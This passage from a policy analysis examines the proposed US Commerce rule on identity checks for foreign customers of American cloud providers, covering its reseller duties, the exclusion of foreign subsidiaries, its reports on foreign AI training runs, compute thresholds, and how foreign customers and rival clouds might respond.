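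Identity checks and reports do not raise revenue, so the Court's reasoning in the tariff case does not apply to them. They are much closer to ordinary regulation, and a ban on an attacker's account resembles the sanctions for which presidents have long used IEEPA. But the ruling shows that the Court will strike down even a president's central economic policy when IEEPA's words do not support it. A company challenging the cloud rule could cite it to argue for a strict reading of the limits on domestic transactions and informational materials. The company would still have to show that the rule crossed those limits, which the tariff case did not define.

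## Foreign resellers of American cloud services

A foreigner who wants to avoid an American provider's identity check could rent the same servers from a foreign reseller, which may not ask who its customers are. Trump wrote in his 2021 order that foreign resellers help foreign actors "evade detection", but the duty to make resellers check their own customers was not added until Biden's 2023 order. If identity checks are worth having, this addition was necessary.

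The larger business groups said little about resellers. The joint letter that CCIA published does not mention them, and Voci's letter for the US Chamber of Commerce mentions them only in passing. i2Coalition and BSA raised the main objections.

### Who knows the customer

In a hypothetical resale chain, an American provider sells capacity to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor supplies a small hosting company in Jakarta, which rents a virtual server to an online shop. Real arrangements vary, but the table shows how knowledge of the customer might be divided among these companies.

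| Company | Contracts with | Billing details it holds | Technical logs it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider | The distributor | The distributor's | Traffic and usage on its machines; logins to the distributor's account |
| Singapore distributor | The provider and the hosting company | The hosting company's | Which machines each hosting company uses |
| Jakarta hosting company | The distributor and the shop | The shop's | The shop's logins to the hosting company's control panel |
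| Online shop | The hosting company | Its own | Whatever it records on its own server |

If the shop's server starts attacking other computers, the provider may notice the traffic but can identify only the distributor. Only the hosting company knows who rented the server, or at least what name the customer gave.

i2Coalition described the same division in general terms. It said that the owner of the infrastructure may have no reason to hold the end customer's contact and payment details, since the reseller manages the relationship and collects the money. It added that resellers guard this information as a valuable asset. A provider that also sells directly could use a reseller's customer list to win those customers for itself.

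### What resellers would have to hand over

Under § 7.303 of the proposed rule, every foreign reseller would need its own customer identification program (CIP), which the American provider would give to Commerce on request. Under § 7.304, the provider would file a certification form for each foreign reseller every year and before supplying a new one. The form would contain the same kinds of information about the reseller as about the provider, such as the number of customers and details of unverified foreign accounts.

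i2Coalition feared that resellers would have to share their customers' contact and payment details with the provider. For the most part, the proposed text does not require this. It defines a customer as someone who contracts for an account, and the shop's contract is with the hosting company, so the hosting company would collect and keep the shop's details. The main exceptions are information about unverified accounts and the reports on foreign AI training, which would pass up through the provider. Even so, a competing provider could learn a good deal from a reseller's customer numbers. Commerce could have reduced that problem by letting resellers send it the sensitive parts of the form directly.

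The rule was supposed to help investigators get customer records, but they could struggle to get records left with a foreign reseller. Section 7.303 would not require a reseller to give a customer's records to the provider or answer an American subpoena. Investigators might have to request the records under a mutual legal assistance treaty, through which governments collect evidence for each other, and that can take months.

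Resellers would at least have to keep the records for two years, so the records could help with a long investigation, though they would be of little use while an attack was under way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently knew that getting records from abroad could be difficult. Before banning accounts from a whole country, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider whether the United States had such a treaty with it and how well officials had managed to get information there.

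Providers could require their resellers by contract to disclose records, but a reseller might break local law by complying. SIIA (2024) warned that the rule might demand more than foreign data-protection law allows. Voci pointed out that some countries' laws treat IP addresses and user logs as personal data. A European reseller would be in a harder position than an American provider, because European privacy law binds it directly and the American rule would not.

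### Resellers of resellers

The proposal leaves unclear how far down the chain of resellers the duty would go. The preamble defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider" that it uses to supply others. The regulation's definition leaves out the quoted words and requires only an account.

Under the preamble's definition, the Singapore distributor is a foreign reseller but the Jakarta hosting company is not, because its account is with the distributor. The distributor would verify the hosting company, but nobody would have to verify the shop. An attacker could avoid verification by using a reseller one step further from the provider.

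Under the wider definition, the hosting company would also need a CIP, and the American provider would have to ensure that it had one, even though the two have no contract. This reading fits the proposal's purpose better, since Trump's order told Commerce to cover any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". But it would make the provider responsible for companies it may never have heard of. A more workable rule would require each contract to pass the duty on to the next reseller, so that each company supervised only the firms it deals with.

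i2Coalition wanted to narrow the duty in another way, by counting an account as a reseller account only if the customer bought the service for resale with the provider's express authorisation. That would protect a provider whose customer rents out part of a server without telling it. Unfortunately, resellers that hide their business from their supplier are probably also less likely to check their customers. BIS could have applied the full duty to authorised resellers and required providers to forbid other resale and stop it when they found it.

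### Supervising a reseller from a distance

A reseller could lose its account if it neglected its customer identification program (CIP) or if its provider received evidence that the reseller was not making "good-faith efforts" to prevent malicious use.

BSA asked BIS to remove the good-faith test, arguing that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge its efforts. This is only partly right, because a provider can see attack traffic leaving its own machines and knows whether the reseller acts on complaints. If a reseller ignored twenty complaints in a row, the provider would have fairly good evidence of bad faith.

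A provider would find it harder to tell whether a reseller was carrying out its CIP. The provider could read the written programme, but would have to look at customer files to know whether staff followed it. BSA did not ask BIS to remove this test. The proposed rule would require providers to "ensure" that their resellers comply, but it does not specify how much checking this takes or give providers a right to inspect resellers' files.

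The Center for AI Policy proposed random sampling of cases for providers. This might also work for resellers if a local auditor examined the sample and sent the provider only the results. Customers' documents would then stay in the country, but the reseller would have to agree to the audit and someone would have to pay for it.

### Thirty days to end the relationship

The 30-day deadline for dropping a reseller would apply once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations on US IaaS Providers*, this covers "actual or constructive knowledge". Constructive knowledge is what a company should have known, so a provider could not safely ignore warning signs.

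The regulation sets no time limit for the reseller to fix the problem before the 30 days would begin. The preamble doesn't mention a chance to fix it, and requires a provider to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence. Commerce would be more lenient in its own inspections, allowing a "reasonable time period" to correct a fault found in a reseller's written CIP.

A provider would also have to end its relationship with a reseller if continuing it "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. Taken literally, this could apply to every reseller, since any additional customer brings some risk. BSA said it was unclear how a provider would assess this. BIS presumably meant a substantial increase, and adding the word "substantially" would have made the proposal clearer.

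Ending the relationship would also cut off the reseller's honest customers. If the Singapore distributor supplied 40 hosting companies with 50 customers each, 2,000 customers could lose their servers because the distributor had neglected its CIP. They would have at most a month to move their websites and data, and less if the news reached them late.

The proposed rule treats a foreign reseller's honest customers more carefully when the government imposes the ban. Before using a special measure against the reseller, the Secretary would have to consider how much people used its services for legitimate business and whether a milder step would be enough. Providers would then have 180 days to carry out the measure. A provider acting under § 7.303 would have 30 days, and the rule would not tell it to consider honest customers. BIS could have required the provider to immediately close the accounts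 involved in attacks and to stop the reseller from taking new customers, while giving existing customers several months to leave.

SIIA expected that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts with customers and resellers to cover the AI reports. Providers would probably also need new terms for CIPs and early termination. A provider that ended a five-year contract early could be sued abroad if the contract did not allow this. BIS asked commenters about these difficulties. A year's preparation might not be enough, because a reseller with several years left on a favourable contract might refuse to change it.

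### An unknown number of resellers

BIS said it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers have that information and they treat it as confidential. It assumed that "roughly half" of American providers had at least one and asked commenters for corrections. The totals in its cost estimate imply 25 percent in the low case (about 6 of 25 providers) and 75 percent in the high case (about 1,378 of 1,837).

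BIS had no count of foreign resellers, so it had to estimate costs per provider. It assumed each provider would need about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to explain the rule to all its foreign resellers and help them set up their programmes. The manager's time, about 120 hours, is generous for a provider with two resellers but gives a provider with 200 only about 36 minutes for each.

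BIS's 120 hours of a manager's time would cost $14,160 at its rate of $118 an hour. If each of the 200 resellers needed a full eight-hour day instead, the cost would be $188,800. For the yearly paperwork, BIS allowed at most a week each from a manager and a lawyer, or 24 minutes to collect, review and file each reseller's information.

BIS left the resellers' own costs out of its estimate because foreign companies would bear them. It also assumed that resellers would comply, so it did not count the business a provider would lose if it had to drop a reseller. Some resellers might move to a foreign supplier, and a reseller that leaves can take all its customers with it.

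BIS expected to get better figures from the certifications once the rule was in force. Asking providers for a confidential count of their foreign resellers first would have made more sense. If most had only a few, they might have been able to afford close supervision. If some had thousands, BIS would have needed a different scheme.

### Lighter duties for resellers

i2Coalition proposed that a provider exempt from the CIP because of its abuse-deterrence programme (ADP) should have the exemption for all its resellers too. It called this a clarification, but it would have been a real change. Under § 7.306, an exempt provider would not need its own CIP but would still have to make its foreign resellers keep one, unless the Secretary separately approved each reseller's security practices. A hyperscaler could therefore stop checking identities while requiring a ten-person hosting company to continue.

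The coalition's proposal would remove that odd result, and an ADP can detect an attack from a rented server no matter who sold it. But the proposal would leave investigators without the names of resellers' customers, as the exemption already might for a provider's own customers. BIS could reduce this problem with the same remedy, by extending the exemption only to resellers that keep payment details and connection logs and agree to preserve them when the provider reports an attack.

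Voci proposed duties that varied with a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, using the Census Bureau's industry categories to sort companies. These would help little with foreign resellers, because the census covers American businesses. Limiting the duty to large resellers would be simpler, but attackers could move to small ones. A reseller's risk depends more on how it does business than on its size. A reseller that sells servers instantly to strangers for cryptocurrency deserves more attention than a much larger one that installs accounting systems for local companies it visits.

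The easiest improvement would probably be to let foreign resellers adopt their supplier's CIP, as the proposal allowed American resellers to do. A provider with 200 foreign resellers could then write one programme and adapt it to local law, instead of collecting and reading 200 different ones. Resellers would still have to check their own customers.

### Foreign subsidiaries

BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries from its definition of an American provider after several commenters argued in 2021 that Trump's order concerned threats from American IaaS products, not those of foreign subsidiaries. The definition would still cover foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of the American company.

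Whether the rule applies depends on how a company organises its business. It applies in full to a Frankfurt data centre that an American provider runs through a branch, but seems not to apply if a German subsidiary owns and runs the data centre. The subsidiary is not an American provider, its service is not operated in the United States, and the service is not "owned by any United States person" unless BIS treated the parent company as the owner.

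A foreign subsidiary that sells space in its parent's American data centres supplies American IaaS to others, so it would seem to be a foreign reseller if it has an account with its parent. The parent would then have to certify the subsidiary's CIP every year. BIS did not say whether it intended this, or whether an arrangement within one corporate group counts as an account.

The exclusion would let large providers reduce their duties by moving foreign customers and servers into subsidiaries, which a small host with one American data centre could not easily do. The gap this creates is limited for hacking, because an attacker who wants to blend in with domestic American traffic needs a server in the United States. It matters more for AI training, because a model trained on a subsidiary's chips in Frankfurt is as capable as one trained in Virginia.

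## Reports on foreign customers training large AI models

The duty to report foreign AI training, in § 7.308 of the proposed rule, would affect far fewer customers than the identity checks, because very few organisations train models large enough to be covered. But to comply, providers would have to know what a customer's programs are doing, whereas they can verify identity from the customer's details.

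According to its text in the Federal Register, Biden's 2023 order had Commerce collect reports on powerful models directly from American developers. For reports about foreigners, the order relied on cloud providers, presumably because the US government has less power over developers abroad. Many of the problems with § 7.308 arise because one company would have to report on another company's work.

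### What a provider would report, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", so a provider might have to report a deal it was still negotiating. The proposal contains no procedure for withdrawing the report if the deal falls through.

BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS took this definition from its export controls, so companies that sell sensitive goods abroad already work with it.

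The 15-day reporting period would start on the day of the transaction or the day the provider learned about it. BIS did not say which date applies when they differ. The later one makes more sense, because a provider can't report a transaction before learning about it.

The deadline for passing on resellers' reports is more of a problem. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its provider, and the provider would have to send that report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller signs a customer on 1 March and discovers on 10 April that the customer is training a large model, the reseller has until 25 April to tell the provider, but the provider's own deadline passed on 31 March. BIS could have fixed this by counting the provider's time from the day it receives the report.

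If a reseller seemed not to be reporting, the provider would first ask it for written confirmation and evidence that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have to suspend the reseller's service until it gave adequate assurances. This penalty would be milder than the one for neglecting identity checks, because the reseller could get its service back.

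The table lists what a report would contain and how much of that information a provider would normally have. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Subject | What the report would contain | Would the provider know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Names, addresses, beneficial owners, payment and contact details, login records | Mostly, if it had verified the customer |
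| Size of the run | Estimated number of operations | It could calculate a maximum |
| Dates | Expected start and completion of training | It would know the rental dates |
| Training practices | The type of chip and other information | It would know the chip |
| Protection of the weights | Policies for storing them and controlling access | Only for its own part of the system |
| Security history | Incidents in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code, or caused other major damage | Only if the customer disclosed them |

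A provider filing a report would have to certify that it is "true, correct, and complete", including the security history of a company the provider may know only as a customer. BIS could ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. BSA called this power vague and overbroad.

BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which might be enough to copy out a customer's details but is hardly enough to find out about four years of security incidents. This underestimate has little effect on the total cost because there would be so few reports. Even if each took 40 hours at BIS's rate of $118 an hour, ten reports a year would cost $47,200. Working out which customers to report would probably cost more than writing the reports.

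Biden's order required a report only to identify the foreign person and disclose that the training run existed. BIS added the other reporting requirements under a clause that let the Secretary ask for more information. Its security questions resemble those American developers had to answer under the order. Developers can answer them because they are describing their own work. BIS may have reused the questions without considering that they would now go to cloud providers, which only rent out the computers.

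### The examples in the proposal

BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet Commerce's technical conditions.

In another example, an American company buys a stake in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for the American company's computing infrastructure. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. Without this example, a cloud company might have argued that such a deal was an investment and not a sale of cloud services. An investor is likely to know what the credits are for, since it will usually have studied the other company's plans before buying shares.

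BIS also described an American company that agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The model is too small to count when they sign, but during training the company changes its procedure, or learns something new about the model's capabilities, and comes to believe the model will meet the conditions. The deal then becomes a covered transaction. In the last example, an American company trains a large model for a foreign client using machines in a building someone else owns, and the company doing the training has to report it.

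In all four examples, the American company learns about the model from an agreement, an investment or its own engineers. None involves a provider working out from its records that a customer has started a training run, the situation that worried the industry most.

The examples are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule. Section 7.308 applies to IaaS providers, but a company that trains a model for a client may not be one, because the client never runs software on the machines. If that company rents its machines from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler sees only an American customer. BIS clearly wanted someone to report such deals, and should have explicitly extended the reporting duty to companies that train models for foreign clients.

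### Which models would count

The proposed definition covers a model that could help with some aspect of a cyberattack and that either meets the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or has other "technical parameters of concern". BIS's examples of such help range from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

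i2Coalition argued that any AI model could help a criminal with something, even if it only generated telephone numbers to dial. To be safe, a provider would have to report every foreign customer who worked with AI. This goes too far for models that are plainly small and harmless, but BIS did not define "technical parameters of concern", so the text sets no clear lower limit.

BSA objected that providers usually lack the information to judge whether a training run might produce a model capable of deceiving people or spreading misinformation. Even the developer may not be sure what a model can do until after training and testing it. A definition based on capabilities therefore works poorly for a report that may be due before training starts.

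BIS planned to issue interpretive rules with precise technical conditions, which would have helped. But under the proposal, a model "shall be considered" large and potentially dangerous "if" it meets the published conditions. BIS did not write "only if", so other models might also count, and a provider that reported every model meeting the conditions could still not be certain it had complied.

BSA wanted the definition of a large AI model to depend on the amount of computation used in training, and suggested the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, and a provider can roughly check the estimate against the number of chips the customer rents.

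### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations involves

The provisional definition in Biden's order covered models that met the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and were trained on a cluster of linked machines in one data centre. The cluster had to have connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The definition lapsed when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

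To see how large such a run is, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the proposal. Chips fall short of their maximum mainly because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

- Chip-seconds: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>
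- Chip-hours: 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million
- Chips needed to finish in 90 days: 69.4 million ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 32,150

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million. No provider could overlook a customer that size. The provider would also have a strong reason to report the deal, because the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $278 million.

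This run might not have met the order's provisional definition. Each chip has a theoretical maximum of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 32,150 chips reach 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, less than a third of the capacity the cluster test requires. A customer would need about 100,000 such chips to meet the test, and could finish the same training run on them in 29 days.

The result depends on which measure of chip performance is used, and the order did not specify one. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, and its advertised maximum doubles again for calculations that skip certain zeros. At the highest figure, 32,150 chips would pass the cluster test, although developers seldom train large models that way.

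The cluster test also made the provisional rule more lenient towards foreign customers than towards American developers. An American company had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever machines it used. It's hard to see a security reason for the difference, because a smaller cluster can produce the same model if it runs for longer. Commerce would have done better to drop the test from its definition.

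American developers also had a much lower reporting threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order set no such threshold for foreign customers, probably because the requirement to report on them was based on a national emergency declared over cyberattacks.

### How many models exceed the threshold

When BIS published its proposal in January 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. In a separate list from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 had used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, much more speculatively, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. By July 2026, the largest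 training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Those three models have been identified, but the real number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. An exact count is difficult because developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold details such as training data size, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

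All three identified models come from American companies. In the mid-2025 list, the largest estimate for a foreign developer's model is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu, which is just over a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If the reporting duty had been in force until then with that threshold, it might not have produced any reports.

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks", would have covered more foreign developers. Seven of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above that level came from companies outside the United States, including France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Not all of those companies would have trained their models on American clouds, so the number of reports would still have been small.

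Epoch AI expects over 200 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030, and it concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold. The large number would be a bigger problem for a government that wants to examine every model than for one that receives short reports on foreign customers. Raising the threshold could leave dangerous models unreported, because a model that can help with cyberattacks does not become less dangerous when other developers build larger ones.

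### Compute as a measure of capability

Epoch could estimate a model's training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, but only to within a factor of 2.2 on average. BSA acknowledged that a compute threshold would miss powerful smaller models.

OpenAI's recent models illustrate the problem. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of data. Developers then train it further, for instance by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers.

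BIS suggested in the preamble that its threshold might count only pretraining. A developer could then stay below it by doing more of the training in later phases. The proposed definition of training is a better basis for the threshold because it includes "any process by which an AI model learns from data", so later phases would count too.

BIS did not say whether providers would have to report customers who adapt existing large models. For example, a small foreign company might download a published model whose original training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then adjust it on a few dozen rented chips. This is training, and it produces a large model. Epoch counts such variants together with the original. BIS could have exempted small adjustments by setting a minimum number of operations for the customer's own work.

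### What a provider can see

Bills show how many chips a customer rented, what kind, for how long and in which data centre. A provider can use this information to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. The 32,150 chips in the example could perform 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days if they always ran at their theoretical maximum speed. Even then they would need 36 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so the provider could safely ignore a shorter rental of the same machines.

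The actual number depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips. At 40 percent of the maximum, the customer reaches the threshold in 90 days. At 20 percent, it gets only halfway in that time and is billed the same amount.

Bills don't show whether a customer is training a model. A company could use the same chips to answer questions from millions of chatbot users or to run scientific simulations. Electricity use and network traffic can help a provider tell these uses apart, and the provider can measure both without reading the customer's data. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips that serve users tend to work in smaller groups and are busier when people are awake.

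These signs are becoming less reliable. When a model learns from its own attempts at problems, much of the computing goes into generating answers, which looks similar to serving users. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding unnecessary computation.

The provider may not know whose model is being trained either. An American company could rent the chips under its own name and train a model for a foreign client. Identity checks would not reveal the client, because they establish only who holds and controls the account.

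Finally, a customer can divide the work among providers. Training one model in several distant places at once is difficult because the chips need to exchange so much data. Training in stages is much easier. The customer saves the unfinished model, copies it to another provider's machines and continues there. If four providers each do a quarter of the work, each performs 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and may not know that the total has reached the threshold. Commerce could not add up the parts because nobody would have reported them.

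Regulators could make this harder by setting a lower threshold for asking questions. For example, a provider might have to ask about the plans of any foreign customer whose rented chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations at their theoretical maximum, which takes about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. The customer in the example would then have to spread its chips over at least 25 providers to avoid being asked by any of them. But many more customers would have to answer, and most of them would not be training a model with anywhere near 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

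### Expertise, confidentiality and trust

i2Coalition argued that providers have no way of knowing when someone is training a model. It added that infrastructure companies probably don't employ people who could judge whether a given program met Commerce's technical conditions.

This is a fair description of many of i2Coalition's members. But a small web host does not have 32,000 linked AI chips to rent. The few companies that do include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models themselves and employ many people who understand training. i2Coalition's objection is much stronger if there is no clear compute threshold, because with one, most small providers could tell from the size of their own equipment that they had nothing to report.

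BSA objected on grounds of confidentiality. Many providers limit their own access to customers' data, and their contracts often forbid them to look at it except in narrow circumstances. Some countries' laws also restrict access. BSA said providers therefore generally can't see a customer's security practices, and lack the technical means to supply some of the other information the proposed report would require.

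Customers have good reason to insist on these limits. A developer's training methods and weights may be its most valuable secrets, and its cloud provider may also be a competitor. If providers had to inspect customers' programs to comply with the rule, foreign developers could reasonably stop trusting them.

But a provider could report chips, hours and network traffic without opening the customer's files. The confidentiality objection is therefore convincing against the questions about training practices, the protection of weights and past security incidents, but much weaker against an estimate of the training run's size. BIS could have removed the requirements that providers could not meet, as BSA asked, and still satisfied Biden's order.

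### The research case for reports from cloud providers

Researchers had argued for such reports before BIS published its proposal. In October 2023, the month of Biden's order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. Egan and Heim expected this to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI.

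Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on selling chips. A government has little control over a chip once it leaves the country, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

The proposed rule would have used only part of that advantage, because Section 7.308 would not have required customers to wait for approval or given Commerce the power to stop a training run it had learned about. Commerce could not have used the special measures for this either, because they depended on evidence of malicious cyber activity, and training a model is not an attack. It would have needed another power, such as export controls, to act on the reports.

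In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and seven co-authors argued that providers could secure infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. Their most relevant claim for § 7.308 is that providers already have most of the non-confidential information needed to tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it has used.

This is a good answer to the claim that providers know nothing about their customers' work. Providers can determine how much compute a customer uses, within reasonable limits, and can often make a good guess about whether the customer is training a model. The argument is less convincing for customers who disguise their work, and *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared before learning from generated answers became such a large part of training. Information from one provider also can't reveal a training run divided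 among several providers, or an American company's foreign client.

The research does not support BIS's questions about security incidents either. Its argument depends on data that providers collect in the ordinary course of business, which does not include whether a customer's model weights have been stolen.

### Asking the customer

i2Coalition proposed that a provider be allowed to rely on its customers' own statements about whether their models meet Commerce's definition. A provider that obtained such a statement would have complied, even if the statement was false.

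Asking customers whether they are training a large model would solve much of the information problem, because they know what they are training and roughly how many operations it will need. Most large developers are established companies that would probably answer honestly. Asking would also protect providers from penalties for failing to detect something they could not see. Its weakness is that the few customers with something to hide could lie.

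i2Coalition's own filing contains a way to improve it. To show that other regulators let companies rely on statements, it cited a federal rule on television captions. Under that rule, a distributor may rely on a programme maker's certification that it has met the captioning requirements, unless the distributor "knows or should have known that the certification is false". i2Coalition did not include this exception in its proposal for AI training.

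Under the exception, a provider would have to compare a customer's statement with the customer's bills. If a customer said it was not training a large model but rented 32,000 linked chips for three months, the provider would have to ask what the chips were for. A plausible answer might be enough if the pattern of network traffic supported it. BIS had asked commenters which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model, and such a mismatch would be a sensible one.

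Under BSA's alternative, foreign customers would report to the government themselves, so providers would not have to disclose customer records. The customers would also answer any questions about their security practices, as American developers were supposed to do under Biden's order.

Neither i2Coalition's proposal nor BSA's would give Commerce much power over a foreign developer that lied. The proposed rule prohibits false statements made to Commerce "directly or indirectly through any other person", which might cover a lie told to a provider. But Commerce would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. The more credible threat is that the provider would cut off the customer's access, which would be expensive for a developer halfway through a $139 million training run.

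## Foreign customers, allied governments and rival clouds

The proposed rule would bind American cloud companies but not their foreign competitors. Many commenters argued that some foreign customers, who dislike having their details within reach of the US government, would therefore move to foreign clouds. American companies would lose sales, and the government would lose sight of the customers it wanted to watch, because it has little power over the companies that would then serve them.

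### Distrust of American access to data

The commenters had good evidence for the first step, mostly from Europe. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad, and Voci reported that European officials regularly criticise the law. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. A replacement took effect in 2023, and SIIA feared that the proposed rule would endanger it.

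ITIF pointed to SecNumCloud, a French security label whose conditions effectively exclude American companies. ITIF said § 7.308 could become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting" and give other governments a new reason to favour local providers.

This evidence concerns governments and courts more than customers. The Japanese and German industry groups that signed the associations' joint letter, which CCIA published, came closest to speaking for foreign customers, but the letter names no company that would leave. The associations reasonably expected foreign customers to worry that providers were collecting identity records for the police, even though only the AI reports would routinely send customers' details to the US government.

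### Whether customers would leave

ITIF wrote that law-abiding foreign customers "might" choose another provider, while SIIA wrote that some would "inevitably" do so. Friedman quotes Amazon Web Services as saying the rule would "potentially" drive customers away. None of these commenters offered a survey, an estimate of how many customers would leave or an example of a customer planning to move.

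i2Coalition gave the most specific reasons. It expected business customers to have the strongest incentive to leave, since they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information current. It also argued that foreign clouds could charge less because they would have no identity checks to pay for. SIIA's own cost estimate suggests that this price difference would be modest. SIIA assumed that cloud companies would spend the same share of revenue on the checks as American banks spent in 2019, about 5.2 percent. If providers passed on the whole cost, prices would rise by roughly 5 percent.

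Some customers could leave US clouds much more easily than others. Someone who wants one cheap server can rent it from a non-US host in minutes. A company that has spent years building its systems around one provider's tools would have to rebuild many of those systems. A developer that needs 32,000 linked AI chips would have had few non-US clouds to choose from in 2024.

USCBC was most worried about emerging markets, where American companies compete with Huawei and Alibaba. It described those two as the largest IaaS providers after the American ones. It also said customers in these markets care less about foreign data collection. If so, American data collection should bother them less too, and they would leave American providers mainly over price or inconvenience. Voci complained that Chinese providers sell below cost to gain market share, but those low prices would attract customers with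 or without the rule.

### What happened in the market

European customers' response to the CLOUD Act partly tests the argument. Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks cloud spending, estimated that European providers held 29 percent of their home market in 2017, the year before the act. Their share fell to 15 percent by 2022 and was about the same in 2025. So European customers kept moving towards American clouds while their governments and courts objected to American access to data.

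This is evidence against a mass departure, but it isn't conclusive, because American companies might have grown even faster without the CLOUD Act. The act also requires nothing of ordinary customers, whereas an identity check would add work and delay to every foreign sign-up.

Synergy put the combined worldwide market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67 percent in early 2024 and about 63 percent in late 2025. Other American companies, such as Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, were growing quickly over the same period, so the fall does not show that customers switched to foreign providers.

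European governments took more interest in local clouds in 2025. In October, the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for "sovereign" cloud services, meaning services under European legal and operational control. American companies responded with their own products. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany with its own European management.

The Commerce proposal did not cause these moves, since it never took effect. Amazon had announced its European cloud in October 2023, three months before BIS published the proposal. In 2025 Europeans worried more about the CLOUD Act and that Washington might cut off services they depended on. Fear of a cutoff grew after the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who was under US sanctions, reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court.

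These events show that some public customers will pay for independence from American law. They also suggest that American providers can keep part of this business by changing how they run their European operations. The proposed rule's exclusion of foreign subsidiaries might have encouraged such changes.

### What the government would lose

The third step is how much business American companies would lose if customers did leave. The identity checks would affect a very large number of foreign customers, most of whom spend little. The AI reports would affect only a few, but losing one customer with a training run like the $139 million example would be expensive.

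SIIA made the best case for the fourth step. It argued that foreign providers may have less experience detecting attacks and be less willing to answer questions from American investigators. i2Coalition added that some might be more open to influence from foreign governments.

The argument is weaker for AI training. Without the rule, Commerce would receive no report on a foreign developer, so it would lose no information if the developer left to avoid one. But while the developer rents American machines, investigators can demand records from the provider, and a later law or export control could cut off access. Neither is easy once the developer has moved to a foreign cloud.

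### Whether other governments should copy the rule

Several commenters feared that other governments would respond with rules of their own, and CCIA was concerned for dissidents and journalists. BSA was concerned that collecting descriptions of providers' foreign customer bases would make it harder for the US government to object, as it does now, when other countries demand broad information from businesses.

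Voci feared a different reaction, in which European governments would require cloud companies to keep and process data inside the EU. Drafts of an EU certification scheme for cloud security had already included such requirements. These rules could also hurt security, because providers detect some attacks by comparing traffic across countries. ITIF cited a 2022 attack that sent a Google customer 46 million requests per second. Google blocked the attack partly because it noticed traffic rising in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Russia at the same time.

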